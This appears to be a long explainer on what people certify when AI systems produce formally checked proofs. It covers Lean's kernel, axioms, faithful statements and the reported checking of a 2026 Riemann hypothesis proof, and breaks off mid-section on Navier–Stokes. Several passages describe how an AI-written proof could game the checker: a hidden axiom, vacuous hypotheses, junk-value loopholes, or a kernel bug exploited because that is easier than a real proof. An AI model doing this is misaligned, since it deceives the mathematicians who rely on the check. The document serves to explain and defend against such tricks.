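# Human explanation and sign-off of AI-produced mathematical proofs

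## What are people asked to certify when a machine proves a theorem?

For most of the history of mathematics, the people who published a proof had found it, understood it and could defend it to colleagues, so there was little reason to ask which of these their names on the paper covered. AI systems now produce proofs that a computer can check completely but that no person has fully understood. Someone still has to tell everyone else what to make of them. In sign-off, a named person or body publicly vouches for a specified aspect of a result and agrees to answer for it. They need to specify the aspect because a person can honestly vouch for one part of a result while knowing very little about another.

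### From a prose proof to a checked one

Take a small theorem, one that The Indian Express used in October 2026 to explain the subject to its readers: the sum of two even numbers is even. Trying a few cases (2 + 4 = 6, 10 + 8 = 18) makes it plausible, but there are infinitely many pairs and nobody can try them all. A proof deals with every pair at once:

> Let a and b be even numbers. Then a = s + s and b = t + t for some whole numbers s and t. So a + b = (s + t) + (s + t), which is a whole number added to itself. Hence a + b is even.

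This is an informal proof, an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that is meant to convince a trained reader and leaves out routine steps. This one omits the rearrangement of s + s + t + t into (s + t) + (s + t), which is valid because the order and grouping of terms don't change a sum. No mathematician would bother to write that step down. In a research paper, though, the word "clearly" can replace a page of work, and the reader has to judge whether the gap is harmless.

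In Quanta Magazine's interview *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, says the main point of a proof is to persuade the reader. He thinks the best check available is for many people to look at the argument from different perspectives and find that it fits with what they already know. Peer review is the organized part of that process. A journal editor sends the manuscript to specialist referees, who read it and advise on whether to publish. Most mathematicians then rely on the outcome without repeating the work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so people rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

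A formal proof leaves nothing for the reader to fill in. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a mathematical proof checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. Hales turned to formal proof after referees spent years reviewing his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it as a whole. Formal proofs have too many steps for anyone to check by hand, so people write them in a proof assistant, software for stating theorems in a fixed logical language and checking each step mechanically. Proof assistants include Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (formerly Coq), but mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research and released in 2013. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean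 for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as his main reason for choosing Lean. Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems that most Lean work uses. By his account, it holds over two million lines of curated code, covering most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of what graduate students learn.

In Lean, the theorem about even numbers and its proof look like this:

```lean
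import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

The top line loads Mathlib. Everything from `theorem` to `:=` is the statement: for natural numbers a and b, if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even. Mathlib defines `Even a` to mean that there is some r with a = r + r. The lines after `by` are the proof, which follows an online beginners' walk-through from ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin. The two `obtain` lines extract the numbers s and t. The `use` line supplies s + t as the number whose double is a + b. Then `rw` substitutes s + s for a and t + t for b, and `ring` does the rearranging that the prose version skipped. Lean turns all this into elementary logical steps, which a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects.

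In Lean, a theorem's statement is separate from its proof. A user can state a claim, even a famous open problem, and write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of the argument. The tutorial *Mathematics in Lean* does this with Fermat's Last Theorem as a joke for newcomers, and Lean marks the proof as missing. In conversation, mathematicians use "theorem" both for the claim and for the claim together with its proof, as Kevin Buzzard points out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. This ambiguity causes trouble with machine-made results because the claim and the argument need different kinds of checking.

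Formal proofs are usually longer than their prose originals. Specialists call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). A proof about the even numbers needs only a few extra lines, but Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and around 500,000 lines. Formalization, or translating mathematics into formal language, was therefore rare and done in teams.

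Then AI systems learned to do the translation (autoformalization), and within months they were also proving new theorems. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. On 4 September Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Buzzard reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The same month, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and on 6 October it released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. In early December, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no human yet fully understood that proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided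 whether to pay its million-dollar prize for the problem.

### Prose, code or both

These results reached other mathematicians in three forms, and the form limits what anyone can vouch for. Some came as prose alone, including more than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts, which had the usual definitions, lemmas and arguments but no Lean code. A referee can treat such a paper like any other. Nobody can run it through a kernel, so confidence in it depends on how carefully people read it.

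Alpöge posted a four-page note with the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but the argument exists only as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports his comment that a printout would be far too long for any human to check. A person can read the statement at the top of such a library and confirm that the software accepts the rest, but cannot read the argument the way a referee reads a paper.

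Other results come as prose and code together. Anthropic describes one, a by-product of an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote the findings up as a paper, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work to see what was new and how it related to earlier results, and another member of staff worked with Claude on a Lean version. This may well combine the benefits of both forms, provided that the prose and code match, but they do not always. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though he adds that OpenAI never claimed it did. Even where the theorem is the same, the proofs can differ. The Indian Express reports on a preprint's argument that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the reasoning in the paper. Someone who has read the prose and seen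 the code compile therefore still has to compare the two.

It also matters whether people understood a proof before it was checked. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, so the machine checked an argument that people had understood for three decades. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked within a day, but people do not yet understand it.

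### Five things to vouch for

Someone who puts their name to a result might be vouching that the statement means what people take it to mean (fidelity), that the proof establishes it (correctness), that somebody can say why it is true (explanation), that the sources and tools are properly acknowledged (credit), or that the result matters (importance). A journal ordinarily covers all five with a single decision to accept the paper. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, separates them in much the same way, sorting the evidence for a claim under six headings. Four of these are fidelity, correctness, human contribution and provenance, and originality and significance. The other two concern whether outsiders can see how the work was done and repeat it. Explanation has no separate heading, though the survey lists exposition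 among the extra demands on a research claim.

The five come apart even for a theorem as slight as the one about even numbers.

People are asked first to certify fidelity, meaning that the formal statement matches the intended meaning. If someone replaces ℕ (the natural numbers) with ℚ (the fractions) in the Lean statement, Mathlib's definition of `Even` still applies, because it requires only some r with a = r + r. The five lines of proof go through unchanged and Lean accepts the file. Every fraction is even in this sense, including 3, since 3 = 3/2 + 3/2. The proof is still correct, but the theorem is now trivially true and is no longer about even numbers in the usual sense. Only a person who knows what "even" is supposed to mean, and reads the statement with that in mind, will catch the change. The same concept can also have more than one definition. The tutorial Learn X in Y Minutes defines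 an even number as one of the form 2 × k, as Mathlib itself once did. For whole numbers the two definitions are equivalent, which takes a moment's thought to confirm. Comparing the definitions that research mathematics needs can take an expert much longer.

A proof can fail on correctness even when its statement is exactly right. A beginner might write: "Let a = 2k and b = 2k. Then a + b = 4k, which is even." The theorem is true and each line follows from the one before, but the argument covers only the case where a and b are equal, because the writer used one letter for two numbers. A hurried reader could miss the error, but Lean would reject the proof because the two `obtain` lines yield two numbers, s and t, and give no grounds for treating them as equal. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof" in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*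 (2026), they vouched for both fidelity and correctness. They certified nothing more, and closed by looking forward to the work that would help explain the proof's new ideas.

A proof can be correct without explaining why the theorem is true. ZIB's walk-through includes a small example, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's `exact?` command, which searches the library for a ready-made answer, finds a one-line proof. That line applies a stronger fact already in Mathlib, that a sum is even exactly when the two numbers are both even or both odd. The kernel accepts this proof just as it accepts the longer one, but a reader learns from it only that the theorem follows from another theorem. A picture explains more. If you lay out each even number as two equal rows of dots and join the rows end to end, you get two equal rows again, and even a child can see from this why the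 sum has to be even. But someone who understands the picture could still type ℚ for ℕ and certify the wrong statement.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists among the field's values that proofs confer the highest degree of certainty and impart understanding. Lean code can be produced with or without that understanding. Taylor thinks that formalizing a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest grasp of it that anyone can have, because it forces a person to find the best way to state the theorem and the most efficient way to prove it. When he only wants to know quickly whether a theorem is correct, he lets a language model write the code. Two files might therefore look much alike even though only one has an author who could lecture on the argument.

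Credit is independent of whether a proof compiles, what it means and how easy it is to explain. Anyone could publish the Lean proof above under their own name, with no mention of ZIB, without changing any of these. An author could also credit every source for the botched proof with k in it. Credit matters more in research. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that the AI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, and checking the Lean code doesn't show what OpenAI owes them. Credit also covers the tools used and whether the result was new. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of AI-assisted work on problems posed by Paul Erdős that separates contributions involving existing literature from other kinds of progress. They also describe an evaluation called First Proof that judges correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

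The last thing people are asked to certify is that the result is important. The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even can have a faithful statement, a correct proof, a clear explanation and full acknowledgments, but no journal would publish it. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University who has edited the journal *Experimental Mathematics*, told the Simons Foundation that journals judge papers on two very separate questions, whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. He said Lean does not evaluate the second at all and will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. A statement can also matter a great deal before anyone knows how to prove it, as the Riemann hypothesis did when mathematicians wrote hundreds of papers and books on what would follow from it. Granville regards judgments of importance as plainly subjective and dependent on the outlook of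 the time. If he is right, someone who vouches for a result's importance is offering an opinion, which a colleague can reject without finding a mistake in the work.

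## What does a computer check of a proof establish?

When Lean accepts a theorem, it has confirmed that a particular formal statement follows from Lean's axioms by Lean's rules, provided the software and hardware worked correctly. How far anyone can rely on this result depends on what the check involves and how much must still be taken on trust.

### How Lean accepts a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has type ℕ, and a function that doubles a natural number has type ℕ → ℕ. Lean treats propositions as types too, and a proof of a proposition is an object of that type. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has a certain type, which a program can do mechanically.

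The form of a statement determines what counts as a proof of it. A proof of "P and Q" is a proof of P paired with a proof of Q. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that every number has a property is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof that n has the property. A proof that at least one number has the property is such a number paired with a proof that it does. Falsehood is a type with no members.

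In Mathlib, the claim that 6 is even means that some r satisfies 6 = r + r, so its proof is a pair:

```lean
example : Even (6 : ℕ) := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The 3 is the number r, and `rfl` (for "reflexivity") is the proof that a thing equals itself. Lean calculates 3 + 3, gets 6 and finds the same number on both sides. If you write 4 instead, Lean gets 8 and rejects the line. Similarly, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even is a function. It takes s with a proof that a = s + s, and t with a proof that b = t + t, and returns s + t with a proof that a + b = (s + t) + (s + t).

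Specialists call such an object a proof term. People seldom write long ones by hand. The `obtain`, `rw` and `ring` lines in the earlier example are tactics, small programs that build the term for the user. A Lean file therefore goes through several stages:

1. Lean reads the text and fills in what the writer left implicit, such as which kind of number a 3 is.
2. The tactics run, sometimes searching through many possibilities, and produce a term.
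3. The kernel receives the finished term and the statement. It works out the term's type piece by piece from a fixed set of rules. One rule is that if f has type P → Q and x has type P, then f applied to x has type Q. Another allows the kernel to unfold a definition or carry out a calculation, as with 3 + 3.
4. The kernel compares the type it has worked out with the statement. If they agree, the theorem joins the results that later proofs may use, and if they differ, Lean reports an error.

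The tactics don't have to be reliable. If a bug made `ring` produce a nonsensical term, the kernel would reject it. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms, and as a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics. A language model can produce a term by any means, including guesswork, and the person using it doesn't need to trust the model any more than they trust `ring`.

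### Axioms and missing proofs

An axiom in Lean is an object that the kernel accepts as having a certain type without a construction. Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat different objects as one for some purpose, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are treated as the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to be non-empty, even when nobody can say which element it is. Mathematicians need this axiom to prove in Lean that every statement is either true or false, a law that ordinary proofs by contradiction rely on.

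Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, also uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. The kernel accepts the result, but Lean prints a warning.

An axiom that the user adds is more troublesome because Lean gives no warning. In this file, `RiemannHypothesis` is Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis:

```lean
import Mathlib

axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis

theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
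```

This file compiles without errors or warnings. The kernel has confirmed that `solved` follows from `shortcut`, which is true but worthless. In a long library, a line like the one that introduces `shortcut` could be thousands of files away from the theorem that depends on it.

The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, has a chapter on guarding against this, *Validating a Lean Proof*. In everyday work, users look for a blue double tick beside the theorem, which appears once the kernel has accepted the proof. The tick appears even if the proof uses an earlier result that ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms solved` lists every axiom that the theorem relies on, directly or through other results. An honest, finished proof should show at most the standard three. For the file above, the list would also include `shortcut`.

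Users may also see `Lean.trustCompiler` in the list of axioms. Some proofs use compiled code for a large calculation because it runs faster than the kernel, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. Trusting such a proof therefore means trusting the compiler too, and external checkers can't repeat the calculation because they don't have access to that compiler.

### The trusted base

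How much checking a proof needs depends partly on where it came from. The manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is sensible even when nobody suspects the person who posted the proof, because no one has read the code.

The danger arises because Lean is a general programming language, and building a project means running its code. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a set of instructions for checking one Lean project, warns that malicious code anywhere in the project or in Lean itself can spoil the verification or destroy files. Code can also add a theorem to Lean's records without having the kernel check it. In a Lean Zulip chat (2023), Adam Topaz objected that users should never be able to add a proof of a falsehood this way.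 Eric Wieser replied that the facility lets people save their work and reload it without rechecking everything.

The tool lean4checker deals with simpler abuses by rerunning the stored proofs through the kernel. For a proof that might be seriously malicious, the manual recommends comparator. Someone first writes the intended statement in a separate file on a machine they trust. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays that data through the kernel and compares the theorem with the trusted statement. Participants in a Lean Zulip chat (2025), including Jason Rute, had proposed a similar checker. They wanted it to trace axioms without using `#print axioms`, which is user-interface code and might have bugs.

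Even when a proof passes a computer check, much else must be right for the result to mean what people take it to mean. A second, independently written checker helps with only some of this.

| What has to be right | How it could fail | Would an independent checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel's code | A bug lets an invalid term through | Usually, unless the second checker has the same bug |
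| Compiler and hardware | A memory fault corrupts the calculation | Usually, if the second check uses a different compiler and machine |
| The project's own code | It adds a theorem that the kernel never saw | Yes, if the checker works from exported data |
| The list of axioms | Someone has added `shortcut` | Only if its user specifies which axioms to allow |
| Lean's logic | The standard rules and axioms contradict each other | No, since every checker applies the same rules |
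| The definitions in the statement | `Even` applies to fractions | No |

The logic is less worrying than its place in the table may suggest. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, cites his earlier proof that Lean is consistent if a certain extension of set theory is. The extension adds to the usual axioms (ZFC) the existence of some very large infinite sets called inaccessible cardinals. Set theorists have studied it for decades, and a contradiction in Lean's logic would mean a contradiction there too. This is strong reassurance about the logic on paper, but it doesn't establish that the kernel, which is a program, implements that logic correctly.

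### Bugs in kernels

A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a proof of something false. Kernels have had such bugs, and Carneiro points to a public list of critical ones in Coq, now called Rocq, that its developers maintain. But nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, across its release history.

Lean 4, the current version, has a less perfect record. Carneiro wrote a new checker for it, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself. It was the first complete alternative to the official kernel, which is written in C++, and it runs 20% to 50% slower but can check all of Mathlib. Lean is also a language for proofs, so he could state theorems about his checker's code and begin to prove them. The work exposed one soundness bug, which the developers then fixed.

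He found the bug while trying to prove that the checking was correct. Ordinary code review and testing had missed it, so nobody knows how many similar bugs remain. A mathematician is unlikely to run into one by accident, since a proof normally has to contain something strange to trigger it. But a language model that has learned to produce files the kernel accepts could come upon a loophole because using it is easier than proving the theorem, and people might not notice in a library too long to read.

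Separately written checkers are the main protection against bugs in the kernel. Hindustan Times argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another, because programmers have written versions in several languages. However, such checkers are not fully independent.

Different proof checkers can share a mistake, because their programmers may work from the same description of the rules or translate the official kernel closely enough to copy an error. Agreement among checkers is most convincing when their designs differ and someone has proved properties of their code.

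### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is defined by the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is a complex number with real part greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size deviates from the general trend.

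The code that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 ran to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). That is roughly eight times as much code as Mathlib contains. In the accompanying note, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had "formalized the arguments without assumptions". Outsiders could test that claim, and Kevin Buzzard's first reaction, in RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?*, was that people should see whether the code compiled at all.

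The proof's reported length of 250,000 pages was a joke, but many reports repeated it, as did Mint (2026) after the check. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge apologizes for the confusion and explains that he finds large numbers funny and hadn't expected anyone to take the page count literally. He also concedes that the Lean code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Untidy code makes a proof harder to read and slower to check, but the kernel applies the same rules to it as to tidy code.

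The first check was to compile the code. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a Lean project records the exact versions of Lean and of the libraries it uses so that other people can build it independently. HuffPost Greece's *Μαθηματικός έλυσε με το ΑΙ την άλυτη από αιώνες υπόθεση Riemann* says that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, and others soon reported in an online discussion that the code ran without errors. According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, dozens of people eventually built the library and obtained the same proof file. This makes it unlikely that a faulty machine or a tampered download explains the result, but it gives no protection against a kernel bug, which all of them would have shared.

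The Lean and Mathlib communities issued their joint statement on 21 November at 13:55, less than two days after the release. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that has developed the language since 2023, endorsed it, as did the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library and dates to September 2025, according to Lean's website. They based their certificate for "both the statement and the proof" on four checks, listed by the French site menow.fr: that the problem was formulated correctly, that the code compiled, that it proved the intended theorem, and that the proof was valid.

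*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib before the proof, so Alpöge didn't have to supply his own. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent comparison tools confirmed that his theorem matched it. This rules out the substitution of an easier claim. People who know the subject still have to judge whether Mathlib's definition is right.

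For the proof, the communities worked from an export, a file that lists definitions, statements and proof terms as data and contains no commands to run. Reading this file could not have run hostile code, although building the library in principle could have. Even if something had tampered with the file during the build, the file would still have had to contain a valid proof of the right statement to pass the checkers.

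The communities ran several checkers on the export. Mint names Lean's official kernel, con-leche and con-ron, along with third-party tools in other programming languages. Con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, which goes well beyond the partial result that Carneiro reported for Lean4Lean in 2024. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as rich as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that a Lean checker never accepts a falsehood must therefore rely on assumptions beyond Lean's logic, such as the extended set theory in Carneiro's result. People also have to trust the software that checked the soundness proof and the machine that runs the checker.

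Sutherland kept a public log of his own checks, which gives the fullest picture of what had finished by 22 November:

| Check | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Compiling the library | All 175,187 modules, no errors |
| Replaying each module through Lean's kernel | All modules passed |
| nanoda, an independent checker in Rust | Accepted the full export in about 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche | Accepted the full export in about 3 min 15 s |
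| lean4lean | All modules passed, five of them only after he raised a limit on computation |
| Axioms behind the five main theorems | Lean's standard three, nothing else |

Head Topics reports the running times, and unwire.hk reports the results for the kernel replay and the axioms. A checker can process 17 million lines in a few minutes because it doesn't have to repeat the search that produced the proof. It receives finished terms and only has to confirm their types. The five modules that first reached a limit had run out of allotted steps, which doesn't mean the checker found an error in them.

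The list of axioms matters as much as the running times. Without it, readers couldn't rule out that the library contained its own version of `shortcut`, since it would still have compiled on every machine. Sutherland also checked whether he could use the proof to derive a different statement known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

Two runs were unfinished when he updated the log on 22 November. According to *Гипотеза Римана*, a report on the Russian site iXBT, they were a replay of the complete export through Lean's official kernel and an end-to-end check of the process. Later accounts by Techno-Science and International Business Times don't give the outcome of either. This probably leaves only a small gap in the checking, because the official kernel had already accepted the modules one at a time and other checkers had accepted the complete export. Still, anyone citing the log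 as evidence should describe both runs as pending on that date.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released shorter versions of the proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shortest, about 76,000 lines, a day later. The tools again found no errors. The checks leave little doubt that the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms, because a remaining error would have to get past checkers with different code, two of which also have proofs of soundness.

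### How much the theorem covers

The joint statement certifies the classical Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeta function alone. Alpöge's library also contains theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, and Sutherland's checks covered those theorems too. A Dirichlet L-function has the form L(s, χ) = χ(1) + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …. The coefficients χ(n), known as a Dirichlet character, repeat with a fixed period called the modulus and satisfy χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n). If every coefficient is 1, the L-function is the zeta function. Other characters let mathematicians study primes in particular sequences, such as the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4.

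The library proves the corresponding hypothesis for every modulus and every character. People often call this the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but some mathematicians use that name for a much broader set of conjectures, including ones about L-functions attached to elliptic curves, number fields and other objects. None of the checks covers the broader conjectures. Alpöge wrote that he expected to prove what he called the Extended Riemann Hypothesis with more time, but there was no Lean code to check for that result.

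## Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by it?

Software confirmed that the theorem Levent Alpöge released was the one that Mathlib calls `RiemannHypothesis`. It could not confirm that Mathlib's statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. A kernel checks a proof term against a formal statement, but mathematicians have known the hypothesis since 1859 through papers, lectures and each other. Anyone who wrote that hypothesis in Lean would produce another formal statement, and a person would have to judge its meaning too. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, an essay on the future of pure mathematics, points out that a proof assistant will certify a flawless proof of a theorem slightly different from the intended one. Only someone who knows the intended meaning can notice the difference.

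### How a statement goes wrong

Take the claim that n − 1 is less than n for every n. For ordinary whole numbers this is plainly true, but Lean can prove the opposite:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 < n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 0) (by decide)
```

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∀ means "for every". The natural numbers in Lean start at 0, and a function must return a value for every input of its type, so subtraction returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. Therefore 0 − 1 = 0, which is not less than 0, and the claim fails at n = 0. Users call such a conventional output a junk value. Another example is 1/0, which Mathlib sets equal to 0.

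A junk value can also make a false claim true. "n − 1 is at least 0 for every n" is false at n = 0 in ordinary arithmetic but true for Lean's natural numbers. This kind of mistake is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. If a bad translation makes a true theorem false, people will fail to prove it and look for the reason, but if it makes a hard theorem easy, they will get a proof and may not notice the mistake.

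Another common fault is a missing condition. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator leaves out "greater than 2", the statement is false for 2. A program could then truthfully report that it had disproved the formal version of a famous open problem.

Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem vacuous (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : RiemannHypothesis :=
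  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

This theorem states that if some natural number n is less than 0, then the Riemann hypothesis holds. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem is true but useless, which logicians call vacuous. The axiom `shortcut` in the earlier example would appear in Lean's list of axioms, but this file uses only the standard three, so checking the list doesn't reveal the problem. The contradiction is easy to see here, but in a research theorem it may arise only from ten hypotheses combined, some of which can be declared far above the theorem in the Lean file. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on Lean's online forum, Rute (2025) mentions inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as a simple way for an AI-written proof to look believable when it isn't.

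A wrong definition is harder to spot because the theorem's statement may be correct as written, as it was with the fractions that counted as even. The reader has to look up each word's definition in the library, then the words in that definition, and so on until everything is familiar.

### Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

Mathlib states the hypothesis in a few lines:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
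  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

`∀ (s : ℂ)` means the statement applies to all complex numbers. If ℂ were replaced with ℝ, the real numbers, the statement would leave out every zero that mathematicians care about.

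The clause with `-2 * (n + 1)` excludes these negative even numbers, which are called the trivial zeros. The numbers begin at −2 because n starts at 0. Without the clause, the formal statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis includes the clause `s ≠ 1` because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean's version has to return one, known as a junk value. Loeffler and Stoll report that the first version of the statement did not account for this. The oversight did no harm because the value Lean returns is (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is Euler's constant, which is roughly −0.98 and not zero. Had the junk value been 0, the number 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and anyone could have disproved the formal hypothesis in a few lines. Loeffler and Stoll warn that AI systems could exploit gaps of this kind.

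Even `1 / 2` needs checking, because Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, so `1 / 2` would be 0. Here the real part of s is a real number, so Lean treats `1 / 2` as a real number too.

The statement's meaning depends mostly on how `riemannZeta` is defined. Mathlib's definition is more complicated than the familiar series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and few readers would recognize it at sight. Using the series to define the function for every s would make the hypothesis false. The series diverges when the real part of s is 1 or less, and Lean gives a divergent sum the junk value 0, so every such s, including s = 0, would be a zero.

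Readers don't have to recognize the definition, because Mathlib also proves that `riemannZeta s` equals the series whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so a reader who trusts the kernel can check these two statements instead of the definition. The statements still need careful reading, because Mathlib's series starts at n = 0, where the term would be 1/0ˢ. Lean defines 0ˢ as 0 for these values of s, and 1/0 as 0, so the extra term is 0.

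Other sources word the hypothesis differently. A problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics describes it in a comment as a claim about zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1, then states it in Lean with Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, which doesn't mention that strip. The version in Fungrim, an online collection of formulas, includes the edges of the strip. All three versions are equivalent, but only because mathematicians proved long ago that every zero outside the open strip is trivial.

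A small change in wording that is harmless for one function can make a formal statement about another false. In *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*, Gomes and Kontorovich use the eta function, η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which equals (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ)ζ(s), instead of the zeta function. Their statement covers only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − 2¹⁻ˢ gives eta infinitely many extra zeros with real part exactly 1, so the statement would have been false if it had included the edges, as Fungrim safely does for zeta.

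### Comparing a theorem with a trusted statement

Comparator checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement, which users call a challenge file. This stops an author from quietly redefining `riemannZeta` in one of 175,187 files, but it doesn't show that the challenge file is right. As Rute explains, a trusted party has to write the statement and can make mistakes.

In the same forum discussion, eleven months before Alpöge's release, Elliot Glazer judged that people had thoroughly scrutinized Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The date matters because nobody yet had a proof that would have benefited from a convenient wording. *Гипотеза Римана* reports that the comparison tools later matched all five main theorems in the library, including this one, to their targets. Those targets include the claims about Dirichlet L-functions, so anyone relying on those claims has to read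 their statements too.

Andrew Sutherland's other test, deriving known equivalents, examines the meaning from a different side. Mathematicians have found many statements that are true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is, and some of them don't mention the zeta function. Jeffrey Lagarias published a striking one in 2002. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the inequality

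σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · log(Hₙ) for every n ≥ 1.

For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, H₆ is 2.45, and the right-hand side is about 12.83. A reader can check a formal version of this inequality without knowing any complex analysis.

Suppose someone assumes Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` and derives the inequality from it in Lean by classical arguments. If a mistake in the formal hypothesis made it trivial to prove, the derivation would give an easy proof of the inequality, which number theorists would surely have found by now. So the formal hypothesis must be about as hard to prove as the real one. This check works only if the derivation uses the hypothesis, because once Lean has proofs of both statements, each trivially implies the other. The inequality must also be translated faithfully, but a mistake there would go unnoticed only if it fit with the mistake in `RiemannHypothesis`.

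### Formal statements that were wrong

Other famous problems have been formalized less accurately. In January 2026, members of Lean's forum examined the version of the Navier–Stokes problem in a public Lean collection of the Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether a smooth fluid flow must stay smooth. Freeman's forum thread *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (2026) records what they found within a few hours.

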